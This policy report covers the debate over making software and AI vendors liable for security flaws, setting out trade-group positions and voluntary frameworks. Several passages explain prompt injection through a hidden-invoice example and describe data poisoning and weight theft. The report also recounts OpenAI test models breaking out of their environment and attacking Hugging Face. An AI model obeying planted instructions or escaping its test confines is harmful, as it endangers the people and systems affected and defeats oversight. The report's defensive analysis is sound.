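# Why technology trade groups prefer voluntary AI security practices to vendor liability

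## The proposal to make vendors pay for insecure software and AI

Vendor liability is the legal duty of a product's maker or seller to compensate people harmed by a flaw in the product. In the United States, car and toy makers have this duty, but software companies mostly do not, at least where the harm is financial. If criminals use a security flaw in a billing program to shut down a hospital's accounts department for a week, the hospital or its insurer normally bears the loss, and the company that wrote the program pays little or nothing.

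In March 2023 the Biden administration proposed legislation to change that, and the debate that followed has since expanded to include AI. Three trade groups represent much of American business in this debate. BSA, the Business Software Alliance, represents companies that sell software to other businesses. ITI, the Information Technology Industry Council, represents technology firms more broadly, including hardware makers. The US Chamber of Commerce is a general business federation whose members include many firms that buy software and some that sell it. All three lean towards voluntary practices, though they ask for different things.

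### Why vendors seldom pay

The main reason is a doctrine called the economic loss rule, which generally bars people from suing in tort (the law of civil wrongs outside contract) when someone else's carelessness causes them a purely financial loss. According to Musser (2025) in *Software Torts and Software Contracts*, the software cases that courts have let proceed involve physical injury. In one, a heart monitor burned a patient's heart, and in another, a chip in a fuel system stalled a truck in an open intersection. Most freestanding software cannot cause physical injury. When it fails, it loses data, exposes data or stops working, so the rule gives its makers near immunity.

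Judges have adopted the rule because they fear unlimited liability between strangers and prefer that parties to a contract bargain over who bears which loss. Musser (2025) explains in *The Problem of Liability Overexposure for Software* why unlimited liability is a serious worry for software. Every customer runs the same code, so one flaw can hit all of them in the same hour, and the losses then spread to people who never bought the product. A few firms often hold most of a market, so a ruinous judgment against one could leave everyone less protected. Musser draws a comparison to a New York case in which a tenant fell down the stairs during a blackout. The state's highest court dismissed the suit, even though the injury was physical, holding that the power company owed a duty only to those who had contracted with it.

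The economic loss rule varies from state to state. When a federal court examined eleven states' versions after the data breach at the retailer Target, it found that six did not on their face bar the claims. Vendors use contracts to block or limit most of the claims the rule allows. Their licences disclaim responsibility or contain a liability cap, which limits what the vendor owes a customer, often to the fees paid. Courts have routinely enforced such terms since roughly the mid-1990s, even where the customer had no chance to negotiate, according to The New Republic's *The Sad State of Software Liability Law*. Makers of physical goods once used the same kind of disclaimer, but courts threw those out as they came to hold manufacturers liable for defective goods, according to Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work*. Software kept its exemption.

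A dispute between Delta Air Lines and the security company CrowdStrike shows the sums at stake. In July 2024 CrowdStrike sent out a defective update, with no attacker involved, and Delta cancelled 7,000 flights. Delta put its loss at $500 million, while CrowdStrike's lawyer said the company's liability should be under $10 million, as the Associated Press reported in *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024). In May 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta try to prove gross negligence, which is more serious than ordinary carelessness. Reuters headlined its report *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025), while Transportation Today's headline was *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*. Both headlines are defensible, because the case survived but the judge dismissed the product liability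 claim. The contract may well cap whatever Delta wins.

Vendors already face some legal risk. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission have penalised companies for poor security after well-known breaches, though Musser points out that such penalties do not compensate the injured. In 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court gave some hope to those seeking recovery from Blackbaud, which supplies software to charities, after a breach at the company. The case is still at an early stage. Law360's *Del. Justices Clear Key Hurdle for Cyber Incident Recovery* lists liability caps among the undecided issues and notes that vendors may respond by tightening their contracts.

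### The case that the market has failed

Critics have objected to this arrangement for decades. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist and one of the best known of these critics, wrote in *New National Cybersecurity Strategy* (2023) that he had argued for vendor liability since at least 2003. The argument for liability is economic. Buyers can compare prices and features but can rarely judge how secure a program is, so a vendor that spends heavily on security gains few extra sales. A vendor that saves the money loses little when a break-in happens, because its customers bear the damage. *Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate*, a survey of 123 writings on the subject by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council think tank, describes the market in much the same way.

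*Cybersecurity's Third Rail* (Dempsey, 2023) compares software vendors to early car makers. Car makers used to argue that they weren't liable to drivers because they sold to dealers, so they had no contract with drivers, and because other firms had made the tires and brakes. In 1916 the judge Benjamin Cardozo rejected that defence and held Buick responsible for a faulty wheel from an outside supplier, since Buick could have tested the wheel and the driver could not. The comparison works well for deciding who is best placed to find a flaw, but less well for deciding who can recover damages. A collapsing wheel injures people, whereas most insecure software causes financial losses, and the economic loss rule is still an obstacle to recovering those.

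Defining which flaws should make a vendor liable is also difficult, because no developer writes perfect code. In a later proposal, which Schneier (2024) discussed in *On Software Liabilities*, Dempsey considered warranty, negligence, product liability and certification as possible foundations for a new law, and concluded that each raises the question of how buggy is too buggy.

### What the White House proposed in 2023

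The Biden administration adopted the critics' argument in objective 3.3 of its *National Cybersecurity Strategy* (2023). The White House wrote that too many vendors ignore good development practice, ship products with unsafe default settings or known vulnerabilities, and include third-party code of unknown origin. Vendors with a strong market position can then disclaim all liability by contract, which weakens their incentive to make secure products.

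The proposal would place liability on companies that fail to take reasonable precautions, not on end users or on open-source developers whose components end up in someone else's commercial product. The White House conceded that even the most advanced security programme cannot prevent every vulnerability.

This wording comes from negligence law, under which a firm is liable only if it fell below the standard of care, the level of precaution the law expects of a reasonable firm. The alternative is strict liability, under which a firm pays for harm from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. Scholars have never agreed on which would suit software. In the DFRLab survey, product liability, which is usually associated with strict liability, had more supporters and more detractors than negligence. Of the 86 articles that discussed both product liability and negligence, only seven endorsed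 both.

The White House then said a statute should stop manufacturers and publishers with market power from "fully disclaiming liability by contract". Under that wording, a small vendor could still disclaim all liability, and a large one could perhaps still limit some of its liability. The White House also said the statute should set higher standards of care for software in specific high-risk scenarios, which it did not list.

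The last element was a safe harbour, which would give legal protection to a firm that could show it had followed named security practices. The White House proposed to base the safe harbour on existing guidance, such as the Secure Software Development Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and to update it as methods improved. The framework's practices include checking third-party components, choosing safe default settings and tracing reported flaws to their root causes. DFRLab describes a safe harbour as a ceiling, because a firm that has reached the listed level gains no further legal protection by going beyond it. A legislature could instead set a floor by listing bad practices that create a presumption of negligence, while leaving judges free to find other practices negligent.

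None of this was law, and the White House could only promise to work with Congress on a bill. In 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had set up, had already recommended making the final assemblers of software and hardware liable when attackers exploit known flaws that the assemblers have left unpatched. Musser objects that nearly all such proposals attach liability to flaws that hackers exploit and ignore other errors. Russian state hackers hijacked a small Ukrainian firm's accounting program for the NotPetya attack of 2017. The proposals would expose that firm to liability, though it could hardly have prevented the attack, but would spare CrowdStrike, whose own faulty update caused widespread outages in 2024.

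### What became of the proposal

When Musser surveyed the field in late 2025, Congress had not acted on vendor liability and the new administration had shown no particular interest in it. Official documents from early 2026 suggest a move away from it. On January 23, Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget, issued *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026). The memorandum rescinded a rule that required federal agencies to obtain a signed statement of secure development practices from software producers before using certain products. Vought called the old process "unproven and burdensome" and left each agency to decide what assurance it needs. Agencies may still use the form for the signed statement.

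The White House published *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026) on March 6. Its section on regulation promises to streamline rules to "reduce compliance burdens, address liability, and better align regulators and industry globally". The document does not specify whose liability it means or whether that liability would increase or decrease. The surrounding words suggest relief for business, and Cybersecurity Dive reported that lighter regulation had been the business community's main request on cybersecurity. The strategy does not propose making vendors pay, which the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) counted among its departures from the 2023 strategy. Five days after the strategy was published, the Congressional Research Service noted in *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) that the promised action plan did not appear to have been released.

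The administration took a similar approach to AI. An executive order on the security of advanced systems relies on developers to volunteer their models for government testing before release, according to Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside*. In October 2026 the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, warned against overregulating AI, as Starks reported in *National cyber director* (2026). By November some senators were backing a bill that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, said would limit the liability of major technology firms. It objected to the bill in *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*.

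### Voluntary practice, mandate and liability

Voluntary practices, like liability, are a way to push vendors towards better security. They are frameworks, standards or pledges that a firm adopts by choice, with no legal penalty for dropping them. Hundreds of companies signed a pledge run by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA’s former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization*. They promised to work towards products that are secure by design, with security built in from the start and safe settings on by default.

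A mandate is a binding security rule that a government body enforces whether or not anyone has been harmed. In the United States, for example, the Food and Drug Administration requires makers of medical devices to adopt and disclose secure development practices before it approves a device for sale. The European Union has gone much further by imposing security requirements on digital products in general.

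Courts impose liability after harm has occurred, and it is the only one of these approaches designed to compensate the victim. DFRLab compares it with agency regulation. Because a lawsuit requires harm, the penalty grows with the damage, but it also depends on the skill and luck of an attacker whom the vendor does not control. Courts can take years to decide what counts as reasonable. An agency can write a rule sooner, but the rule may become outdated.

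These routes can easily be combined, as with the NIST framework. The framework itself is guidance that any firm may ignore. Under the rule that Vought rescinded, firms selling to federal agencies had to attest to practices drawn from it, and a false statement could expose them to a suit under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. Under the 2023 proposal, following the framework would have helped a vendor defend itself against claims by its customers. A trade group's praise for the framework is therefore very weak evidence of its view of liability unless the group also says what legal consequence it wants to attach to the framework.

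### What AI adds

AI systems are software, and Musser sees no reason a general liability law would exclude their developers. AI systems have the ordinary flaws of software and some less familiar ones.

The best-known attack on AI systems is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the system will read. For example, an AI office assistant that summarises incoming mail might receive a supplier's invoice containing an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward the last ten contracts to an outside address. The employee never sees the instruction, but the assistant's language model receives the employee's request and the text of the invoice as one stream of words, and may act on the hidden instruction as if the employee had typed it.

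Attackers can tamper with training data before a model is trained. An attacker might publish hundreds of code samples with the same subtle weakness, hoping that a developer will collect them to train a programming assistant, which would then suggest code with that weakness to its users. Attackers can also steal a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, which hold nearly everything that makes the model work. A thief who copies them can run the model privately, remove its safeguards and use it to write malicious software.

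Each case divides responsibility differently between the developer, which builds the model, and the deployer, which puts it to use. In the invoice case, the developer built a model that followed a stranger's instructions, but the deployer gave it access to the contracts and permission to send mail. Tampered data raises the same question as the Buick case, which is how thoroughly a manufacturer must test parts it did not make. When weights are stolen, the developer is itself a victim, and the people harmed most may have no connection to it.

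### Attacks on AI and attacks by AI

In all these examples, a human attacks an AI product. Public debate often confuses this with a separate problem, in which an AI agent (a system that takes actions, such as running code or sending messages, with little human direction) breaks into other people's systems. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes a case from July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software when the models broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the police before it knew whose models were responsible.

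The law treats an attack on an AI product differently from damage done by a firm's own agent. The victim of an attack is usually a customer, whose contract probably disclaims or caps the vendor's liability. The vendor can also blame the attacker, and courts are wary of making one person pay for another's crime. When a firm's own agent does the damage, the victim may be a stranger who never agreed to any disclaimer, and there may be no outside criminal to blame. Both differences seem to strengthen the victim's claim, but the economic loss rule could still defeat it if the victim lost only money.

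Staff of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that long-established measures, such as isolating the test environment better and monitoring it more closely, could have prevented or limited the incident. Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly (2026), in *EFF to Lawmakers*, therefore want new law to focus on unreasonable risk-taking by AI companies, which is close to a negligence standard. A Senate subcommittee, the FTC and several state attorneys general have opened inquiries. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, warn investigators against the phrase "rogue agent" because it draws attention to the model's behaviour and away from the managers who decided how to run the test.

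The two problems can also occur together. An attacker who plants an instruction in a web page might turn one company's agent against another company's network. The injured company could then pursue the attacker, the agent's deployer and its developer, but the attacker would probably be the hardest to find.

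## What the trade groups and large firms have asked for

None of the main trade groups has asked Congress to make vendors pay for insecure software. When the White House proposed it in 2023, BSA was friendly to the idea and ITI was sceptical, while the US Chamber of Commerce wanted business to accept binding security rules in exchange for legal protection. Microsoft, Google and AWS, Amazon's cloud division, have said less about liability than their trade groups have, although Google set out a fairly detailed position in 2025.

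### BSA

On the day the strategy came out, BSA's president, Victoria Espinel, said it offered a "thoughtful path" for industry and government to work together, according to Volz (2023) in *BSA Says National Cyber Strategy Offers “Thoughtful Path”*. Her praise was for the document as a whole and did not commit BSA to vendor liability. BSA's policy director, Henry Young, went further a few days later, saying that shifting liability onto companies with poor security might help the industry by curbing "fly-by-night operators" with no interest in staying in the market, as Ratnam (2023) reported in *BSA and Its Members Committed to Secure Software*. Young also said that established firms selling to businesses already invest heavily in security. On that view, most of the new liability would fall on companies outside BSA. At the end of March he was still optimistic about how a liability regime might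 develop, according to Groll (2023) in *BSA Emphasizes Software Companies Value Security for Their Customers*.

BSA was most interested in the safe harbour. In April, Young named BSA's own Framework for Secure Software and the NIST framework, which the White House had also chosen, as starting points for a market that rewards secure vendors. Friedman (2023) reported in *Software group sees opportunity to engage with ONCD, Congress on liability protections* that Young wanted any guidance to be flexible, because work on one security practice takes time away from others.

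In June BSA asked more specifically for a completed government form to count towards the safe harbour, according to Friedman (2023) in *BSA Urges CISA to Use Common Self-Attestation Form for Software*. The government was preparing this form for the signed security statements that Vought made optional in 2026. Vendors that already sold to federal agencies would have needed the form anyway, so getting legal protection would have taken them little extra work. They could also have relied heavily on their own statements to prove reasonable care.

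By late 2024 Young sounded less favorable to liability. He told the news site The Record that the more time companies spend thinking about liability, the less they may spend on "higher-value activities", though he added that BSA remained open to discussing any way to improve software security. The Record's *The struggle for software liability* also describes a meeting that BSA hosted that spring between its members and White House officials. Young's earlier and later remarks do not strictly conflict, since a firm can support liability for careless rivals and still fear the cost of defending itself.

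BSA's 2026 filings focus on standards. In January, BSA (2026) strongly supported the aims of a new draft of the NIST framework and noted that the draft cites BSA's framework nearly 40 times. A safe harbour built on the NIST framework would therefore protect vendors that follow practices BSA helped to define. In March comments to NIST on AI agents, BSA (2026) recommended modernising traditional cybersecurity defences without replacing them.

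### ITI

ITI raised its doubts the day after the White House published the strategy. Its general counsel, John Miller, objected to a law that would stop vendors from disclaiming liability by contract, arguing that it would interfere with agreements between private parties. He also challenged the premise that bigger companies "are somehow cutting corners", and ITI asked what evidence the administration had that technology firms were neglecting security. Miller warned that distorting market incentives and contracts could produce the opposite of what the government wanted. According to Nextgov's *Tech trade group leery of new regulations proposed in Biden's cyber strategy*, he thought the safe harbour might ease some of his concerns but had many questions about how it would work.

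ITI was more relaxed about the strategy's plans to regulate critical infrastructure, such as power and water. Defense Daily's *Tech Industry Reps See Thoughtful Approach To Regulations In Cyber Strategy* reported that ITI officials expected the administration to review existing powers thoroughly before adding to them, but were unsure whether new rules would be necessary or even effective.

In February 2024, ITI asked CISA to promote software that is "secure by operation" as well as secure by design, and called cybersecurity a "shared responsibility" (Livesay 2024, *Tech group urges CISA to consider promoting secure software deployment*). This is sensible engineering advice, because a careless customer can make well-designed software insecure. Shared responsibility would also matter in court. If a hospital waits six months to install a security update and criminals use the flaw in the meantime,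 the vendor can argue that the hospital failed to do its share.

In its 2025 recommendations to the National Cyber Director, ITI mostly called for reducing and aligning regulation. Computer Weekly's *US trade body calls on Washington to cut cyber red tape* lists a narrower incident-reporting law and a unified certification system among the requests. But ITI wanted the government to do more in some areas, including by providing secure funding for the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities.

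### The US Chamber of Commerce

The Chamber had set out its terms two years before the White House strategy. In *Cybersecurity Policy Principles*, Roberti, Eggers and Voci (2021) wrote that Congress should let businesses meet new security requirements by following recognised standards, with a choice of standards where possible. In exchange, businesses would get at least an affirmative defence, meaning they could defeat a claim by proving that they had followed the standard. For some programmes, the Chamber wanted broader protection against lawsuits after a cyberattack.

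The Chamber modelled its version of a safe harbour on a 2018 Ohio law, which gives businesses an affirmative defence against tort claims over data breaches if their security programme follows an accepted industry standard. If thieves steal patient records from a chain of clinics and the patients sue, for example, the clinics can defend themselves by showing that they followed such a standard. The company that wrote the records software may not be involved in the case. The Chamber's safe harbour thus protects software buyers as well as vendors, which suits a federation with both among its members.

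In October 2023 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) asked for a "national cyber law" with four elements:

- security measures drawn from international consensus standards
- an affirmative defence and protection from "frivolous lawsuits"
- preemption of substantially similar state cybersecurity rules
- a White House office to align state, federal and foreign requirements

The Chamber said such a law would make clear that federal agencies have authority to mandate minimum security for the businesses the law covers. It was willing to accept a mandate if the law also included lawsuit protection and preemption, but its offer did not include vendor liability. Its main complaint was duplication, since the Chamber and its members deal with more than 100 cybersecurity laws, frameworks and standards worldwide. It wanted agencies to justify in writing any departure from consensus standards. It conceded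 that standards bodies can be slow and may fall behind new technology. In those cases, it preferred rules that specify outcomes.

The Chamber has not supported every voluntary measure on AI. In a filing to the White House science office, Richards (2025) strongly supported a federal AI strategy that preempts state law, except in fields that states have always regulated, such as insurance. He also asked the administration to dissolve the voluntary AI commitments of 2023 and to revise NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. One reason was that state legislation increasingly cites the framework as "a de facto regulatory baseline".

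According to *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), once NIST publishes a voluntary standard, courts are likely to use it as a benchmark for reasonable care in negligence cases, while insurers and government buyers write it into their own conditions. A firm that ignores the standard may then look careless. The Chamber is happy for a standard to give firms a legal defence, but much less happy for a state to make following it a legal duty.

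In October 2026 the Chamber testified on a package of New York City AI bills that cover far more than security flaws. It opposed bounties for whistleblowers and a private right of action, which would let people sue companies directly instead of relying on public authorities to enforce the law (Tomkowitz, 2026). The Chamber warned that these provisions could encourage speculative litigation without necessarily improving safety, and that the package as a whole would create "overlapping liability structures". It also objected to requiring outside validation before a company can market or deploy an AI system, and proposed risk assessment and documentation instead, limited to clearly defined high-risk uses. It supported emergency planning and protection for employees who report public safety concerns in good faith.

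### Google, AWS and Microsoft

Google seemed to welcome more responsibility in February 2023, shortly before the White House published its strategy, but it did not mention legal liability. Two CISA officials had argued that companies sell unsafe products and leave customers to bear the burden. Google (2023) replied that companies should be responsible for cyberattacks and that products should be secure by design. It cited its own accounts, where it had turned on a second login step by default for hundreds of millions of people. It called on companies to "step up on their own" and work with governments.

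Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), submitted as comments on the Trump administration's AI plan, proposes that whoever has the most control over a step in building or using an AI system should bear the responsibility, and any liability, for that step. Google argued that a developer often cannot see how a deployer uses its model, and that developers should not be responsible for misuse by customers or end users. It said developers should instead give deployers the documentation they need to comply with the law.

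Fortune (2025) noted that Google could accept federal rules aimed at specific applications of AI. The company wanted Congress to preempt state laws affecting frontier models, the most capable ones, and argued that technical standards often keep pace with the technology better than terms fixed in law.

The control principle is harder to apply to the earlier example of an invoice with hidden instructions. The attacker is neither a customer nor an end user, so Google's exemption for misuse does not clearly cover the case. Control is also split between the developer and the deployer, so a court would still have to decide whose part of the process failed.

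Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* criticised the misuse exemption with a more extreme example: someone uses a future Google model to create a new pathogen, and Google escapes responsibility because it did not know. The idea behind the exemption has since gained official support. According to Tran's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* (2026), the White House advised in March 2026 against letting states hold AI developers responsible for other people's unlawful use of their models.

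AWS has focused on securing AI agents. Its *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* summarises the comments it sent to NIST in 2026, which recommend extending existing frameworks to cover agents. AWS's main advice is to put firm limits outside the model, in a "security box" that controls which tools and data an agent can reach. Instructions to the model are not enough, because prompt injection can override them. AWS sells products for building such a box, but according to Wallsten and Oh Lam, the security company CrowdStrike and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also want at least one layer of enforcement outside the model.

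AWS took no position there on vendor liability, and mentioned liability only to warn that asking people to approve every agent action shifts it onto reviewers who are bound to fail. Its technical advice could still influence a negligence case. If courts treated the security box as part of the standard of care, a deployer that let its assistant read mail from strangers and send out contracts without one would probably look careless. The developer could also argue that nobody should have relied on the model to refuse.

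Microsoft's view of liability is the hardest to establish. Wallsten and Oh Lam attribute no position on vendor liability to it. They list it among the firms that want NIST to extend its existing frameworks to agents, and report that both Microsoft and the AI developer Anthropic think current federal definitions of a security incident do not fit harm caused by an agent acting with authorisation. Microsoft's view cannot be inferred from its memberships either, because it belongs to both BSA and ITI, which responded so differently in 2023.

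Silence about liability in a 2026 filing is weak evidence of a firm's position, because a firm could answer all of NIST's questions without saying who should pay for a breach. NIST had asked about threats, defences, testing and monitoring, and about how government could help firms adopt agents securely. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) highlights three roles for government: offering guidance, helping firms share information and promoting standards.

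### The objections to liability

The Record collected the industry's main objections in late 2024. Opponents argue that liability would burden vendors with compliance costs and distract them from improving security. They say phishing, in which criminals trick people into handing over passwords or other access, is a bigger problem than insecure software. They also consider it unfair to punish vendors for flaws that criminals exploit, a situation that car and food makers rarely face.

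Industry leaders also argue that the market already gives vendors enough reason to take security seriously, because those that neglect it lose money and reputation, and customers can negotiate better terms. If the government wants to push vendors harder, opponents of liability would prefer that it encourage corporate boards to oversee security. They fear that a long effort on liability would take government attention and resources away from better policies.

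Another concern is the effect on innovation. In comments to NIST on AI agents, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026), a technology trade group, argued that voluntary frameworks and consumer protection law already provide a baseline for security and accountability, and that overlapping or conflicting laws could stifle innovation. Its argument was about new laws in general.

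### Was the reaction in 2023 muted?

In July 2023 Just Security's *Bugs in the Software Liability Debate* called the trade groups' response to the White House proposal "surprisingly muted" and suggested they might be ready to accept some form of liability. That describes BSA reasonably well, but not ITI, which had objected within a day.

A simpler explanation for the groups' silence is that there was no bill to oppose. *Industry awaits details on software liability legislation under Biden national cyber strategy* (Friedman, 2023) reported that, five days after the strategy came out, stakeholders were "cautiously optimistic" but were withholding their views until they saw more detail. The acting National Cyber Director expected the work to take years. The groups risked little by staying silent, while open opposition might have lost them influence over the safe harbour. By late 2024, with the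 White House still consulting, The Record found software companies and their allies strongly opposed to far-reaching proposals. Most of them were probably waiting in 2023, though BSA seems to have been willing to consider a regime that spared firms with good practices.

Just Security also suggested that large vendors might support demanding standards to keep out smaller competitors. Young's comment about fly-by-night operators fits that theory but is weak evidence for it, since a company can have good reasons to want careless rivals gone.

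### Where they part

The groups mean different things by a safe harbour. In 2023 the White House proposed one to limit the new liability it wanted to create, and BSA's proposals started from that plan. The Chamber wants protection from claims that people can already bring, whether or not Congress creates any new ones. A law granting that protection could leave victims of insecure software with fewer claims than they have now.

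The Chamber and CCIA want much broader preemption than Google, whose 2025 request concerned frontier models. CCIA's economist estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions. The campaign has gone badly so far. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 despite CCIA's request for a veto, and a leading House bill is now being redrafted to let stronger state laws survive.

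In September 2026, technology leaders including AI chief executives Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI asked for more government regulation of AI, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). President Trump led the opposition and dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy". A month later, the Chamber testified against much of the New York City package.

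The executives and the associations disagree less about liability than this suggests. Oversight usually means a mandate, such as compulsory testing before release, and a company can support that without agreeing to compensate anyone. The Chamber itself has offered to accept federal minimum standards for cybersecurity. The two groups disagree more clearly about how much government should require of AI developers before they release a model.

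The table compares the positions, with a dash where the filings and remarks cited leave a question open.

| | Vendor liability | Mandates | Safe harbour | Preemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSA | Open to it in 2023, cooler by late 2024 | Prefers flexible guidance | Yes | – |
| ITI | Sceptical | Wants fewer, better aligned rules | Possibly | – |
| US Chamber | Not part of its offer; opposes private lawsuits in New York City's AI bills | Accepts federal minimums in exchange for protection | Yes, for software buyers too | Yes, with exceptions such as insurance |
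| CCIA | Points to existing consumer law | Prefers required outcomes to required methods | – | Yes |
| Google | Follows control; none for customers' misuse of AI | Accepts rules for specific AI uses | – | Yes, for frontier AI |
| AWS | – | Wants existing NIST frameworks extended | – | – |
| Microsoft | – | Wants existing NIST frameworks extended | – | – |

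## The voluntary practices and how well they are kept

As an alternative to liability, technology firms offer frameworks for securing AI systems and public pledges to follow good security practice. Much of the advice is sound, but there is little evidence that firms follow it, because few of the frameworks and pledges include any outside check. In the most detailed study of an AI pledge, the average signer had publicly documented only about half of what it promised.

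### Google's Secure AI Framework

Google introduced its Secure AI Framework (SAIF) in June 2023 as guidance for any organisation that builds or uses AI. Google divides it into six elements:

1. Extend existing security to AI. A firm should protect its AI systems with the defences and expertise it already has, and adapt them as threats change.
2. Extend detection and response. Staff should monitor what goes into and comes out of a model, and use intelligence about attackers to anticipate their next moves.
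3. Automate defences, since attackers will probably use AI to work on a larger scale.
4. Apply consistent controls, so that every AI tool in the organisation gets the same protection.
5. Keep testing and adjusting. Firms can have "red teams" attack their own systems, then use the results to update training data, models and defences.
6. Judge AI risks in context, by examining the whole business process in which the model works, including where its data came from.

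The earlier example of an email assistant that reads an invoice with hidden instructions illustrates the first element. Google compares prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and a badly written program runs them. Programmers defend against SQL injection partly by cleaning and limiting what users can enter. A company could protect its email assistant the same way, by removing white-on-white text from incoming messages before the model reads them and cutting off unusually long ones.

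That would stop the invoice attack as described, but not a criminal who wrote the same request in ordinary visible English, because a filter cannot reliably tell a malicious request from a genuine one. A language model also has no separation between commands and data like the one programmers can enforce in a database. The old defences are worth having, but the company also needs to limit what the assistant can do, as AWS recommends.

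Google security advisers Chuvakin and Stone make a similar point about context in *SAIF in the real world*. They compare an internal assistant for new employees, a public chatbot, and a customer service agent that can cancel orders and buy replacements. Prompt injection is possible in all three, but it is most dangerous in the agent, which can act on the attacker's instructions. By the same reasoning, an email assistant that can send contracts to outside addresses is much riskier than one that only writes summaries, even if both use the same model.

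Google has since added guidance for AI agents. Curry and Chuvakin (2025), in *Implementing Secure AI Framework Controls in Google Cloud*, list agent permissions, user authorisation and observability as its main subjects. For the email assistant, this could mean denying it access to the contracts folder, asking the employee to approve any message with an attachment, and logging everything it does. The guidance ties each SAIF control to steps a customer can take in Google Cloud, so it also promotes Google's products. Google also offers an online risk assessment, but firms fill it in themselves.

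### CoSAI, Microsoft and AWS

Google co-founded the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group run as a project of the standards body OASIS Open. Other founding members include Anthropic, Cisco, IBM, Intel, Nvidia and PayPal. Google brought SAIF to the coalition and describes the group as a way to expand the framework with industry allies. CoSAI's work covers the AI supply chain, the governance of AI security risks, and the use of AI by defenders. Guidance written jointly by competitors would probably carry more weight than one company's advice as evidence of the standard of care.

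Microsoft's nearest equivalent is its Secure Future Initiative, a programme to improve the security of its own products. CISA has praised it as a "beacon of proactive security". According to Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal*, Microsoft reported in April 2025 that it had put the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers on high-priority security work for 11 months. That is a huge effort, but the figure doesn't measure how much safer customers became.

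Under its shared responsibility model, AWS protects the data centres, hardware and underlying services, while customers protect what they build on them, including their data and access settings. If the email assistant ran on AWS, AWS would be responsible for a break-in at the data centre, and the customer for the decision to let the assistant read strangers' mail and send out contracts. Curry and Chuvakin make a similar division for Google Cloud. This division is reasonable, since only the customer knows which contracts are confidential, but it leaves much of the risk of prompt injection with the customer.

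### CISA's Secure by Design pledge

The CISA pledge covers business software in general. It opened in May 2024 with 68 signers, including Microsoft and Google, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *68 Software Firms Sign CISA’s Secure-by-Design Pledge*. AWS appears in CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge Signers*. Each company promised a good-faith effort to show measurable progress within a year towards seven goals:

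- getting more users to log in with a second step as well as a password
- reducing default passwords
- reducing at least one whole class of vulnerability
- getting more customers to install security updates
- publishing a policy that lets outsiders test products and report flaws
- reporting vulnerabilities openly and in enough detail to show their causes
- helping customers gather evidence of break-ins

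None of the goals is specific to AI. A second login step would help protect the accounts employees use to access an AI assistant, but a company could meet every goal without doing anything about prompt injection or tampered training data.

AWS reported that it had required more customers to use a second login step and had added passkeys, which replace passwords. Microsoft gave customers until October 2024 to turn on a second step. It also promised to publish records of all vulnerabilities in its cloud products, which goes beyond the pledge. Google published a white paper in October 2024 on its progress towards the seven goals. The paper focused on what Google had "already accomplished over the past two decades". Most of that work must predate the pledge, so the paper is weak evidence that signing changed Google's behaviour.

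The pledge does seem to have changed what some smaller firms do. Shane Fry, chief technology officer of RunSafe Security, told Congress that signing had sped up his company's plans to publish more about the security of its software.

### The industry's case for flexibility

Fry was speaking at a House hearing in December 2024. The transcript, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Design vs. Default* (2025), contains a detailed defence of voluntary rules by Jim Richberg of the security company Fortinet, who had co-led the industry's side of drafting the pledge. He said CISA and the industry had agreed on what signers should achieve and left each firm to decide how, so that the pledge could suit both small start-ups and the largest vendors.

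Heather Adkins, Google's vice president for security engineering, said that a company that invites outsiders to report flaws before it has improved its code will receive thousands of reports about problems it already knows about. A rule with a single deadline could push firms to invite reports too early. The subcommittee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, said the initiative had worked "because it has been voluntary" and warned that firms would stop cooperating if the government imposed requirements they could not meet.

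Flexibility also had a drawback, which Garbarino himself raised. The pledge accepts any kind of second login step, including codes sent by text message, which attackers can intercept. Garbarino asked whether a minimum security standard shouldn't itself be secure. Richberg replied that any second step is better than a password alone, and that the drafters had not wanted potential signers to find the goals too hard. Voluntary pledges generally have this weakness, because drafters need signatures and so have a reason to ask for less.

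Richberg also said that the approach would succeed only if customers valued it. Few of the executives he met had heard of Secure by Design, he said, though almost all were interested once they knew about it. A vendor gains little from the pledge if its buyers don't know about it.

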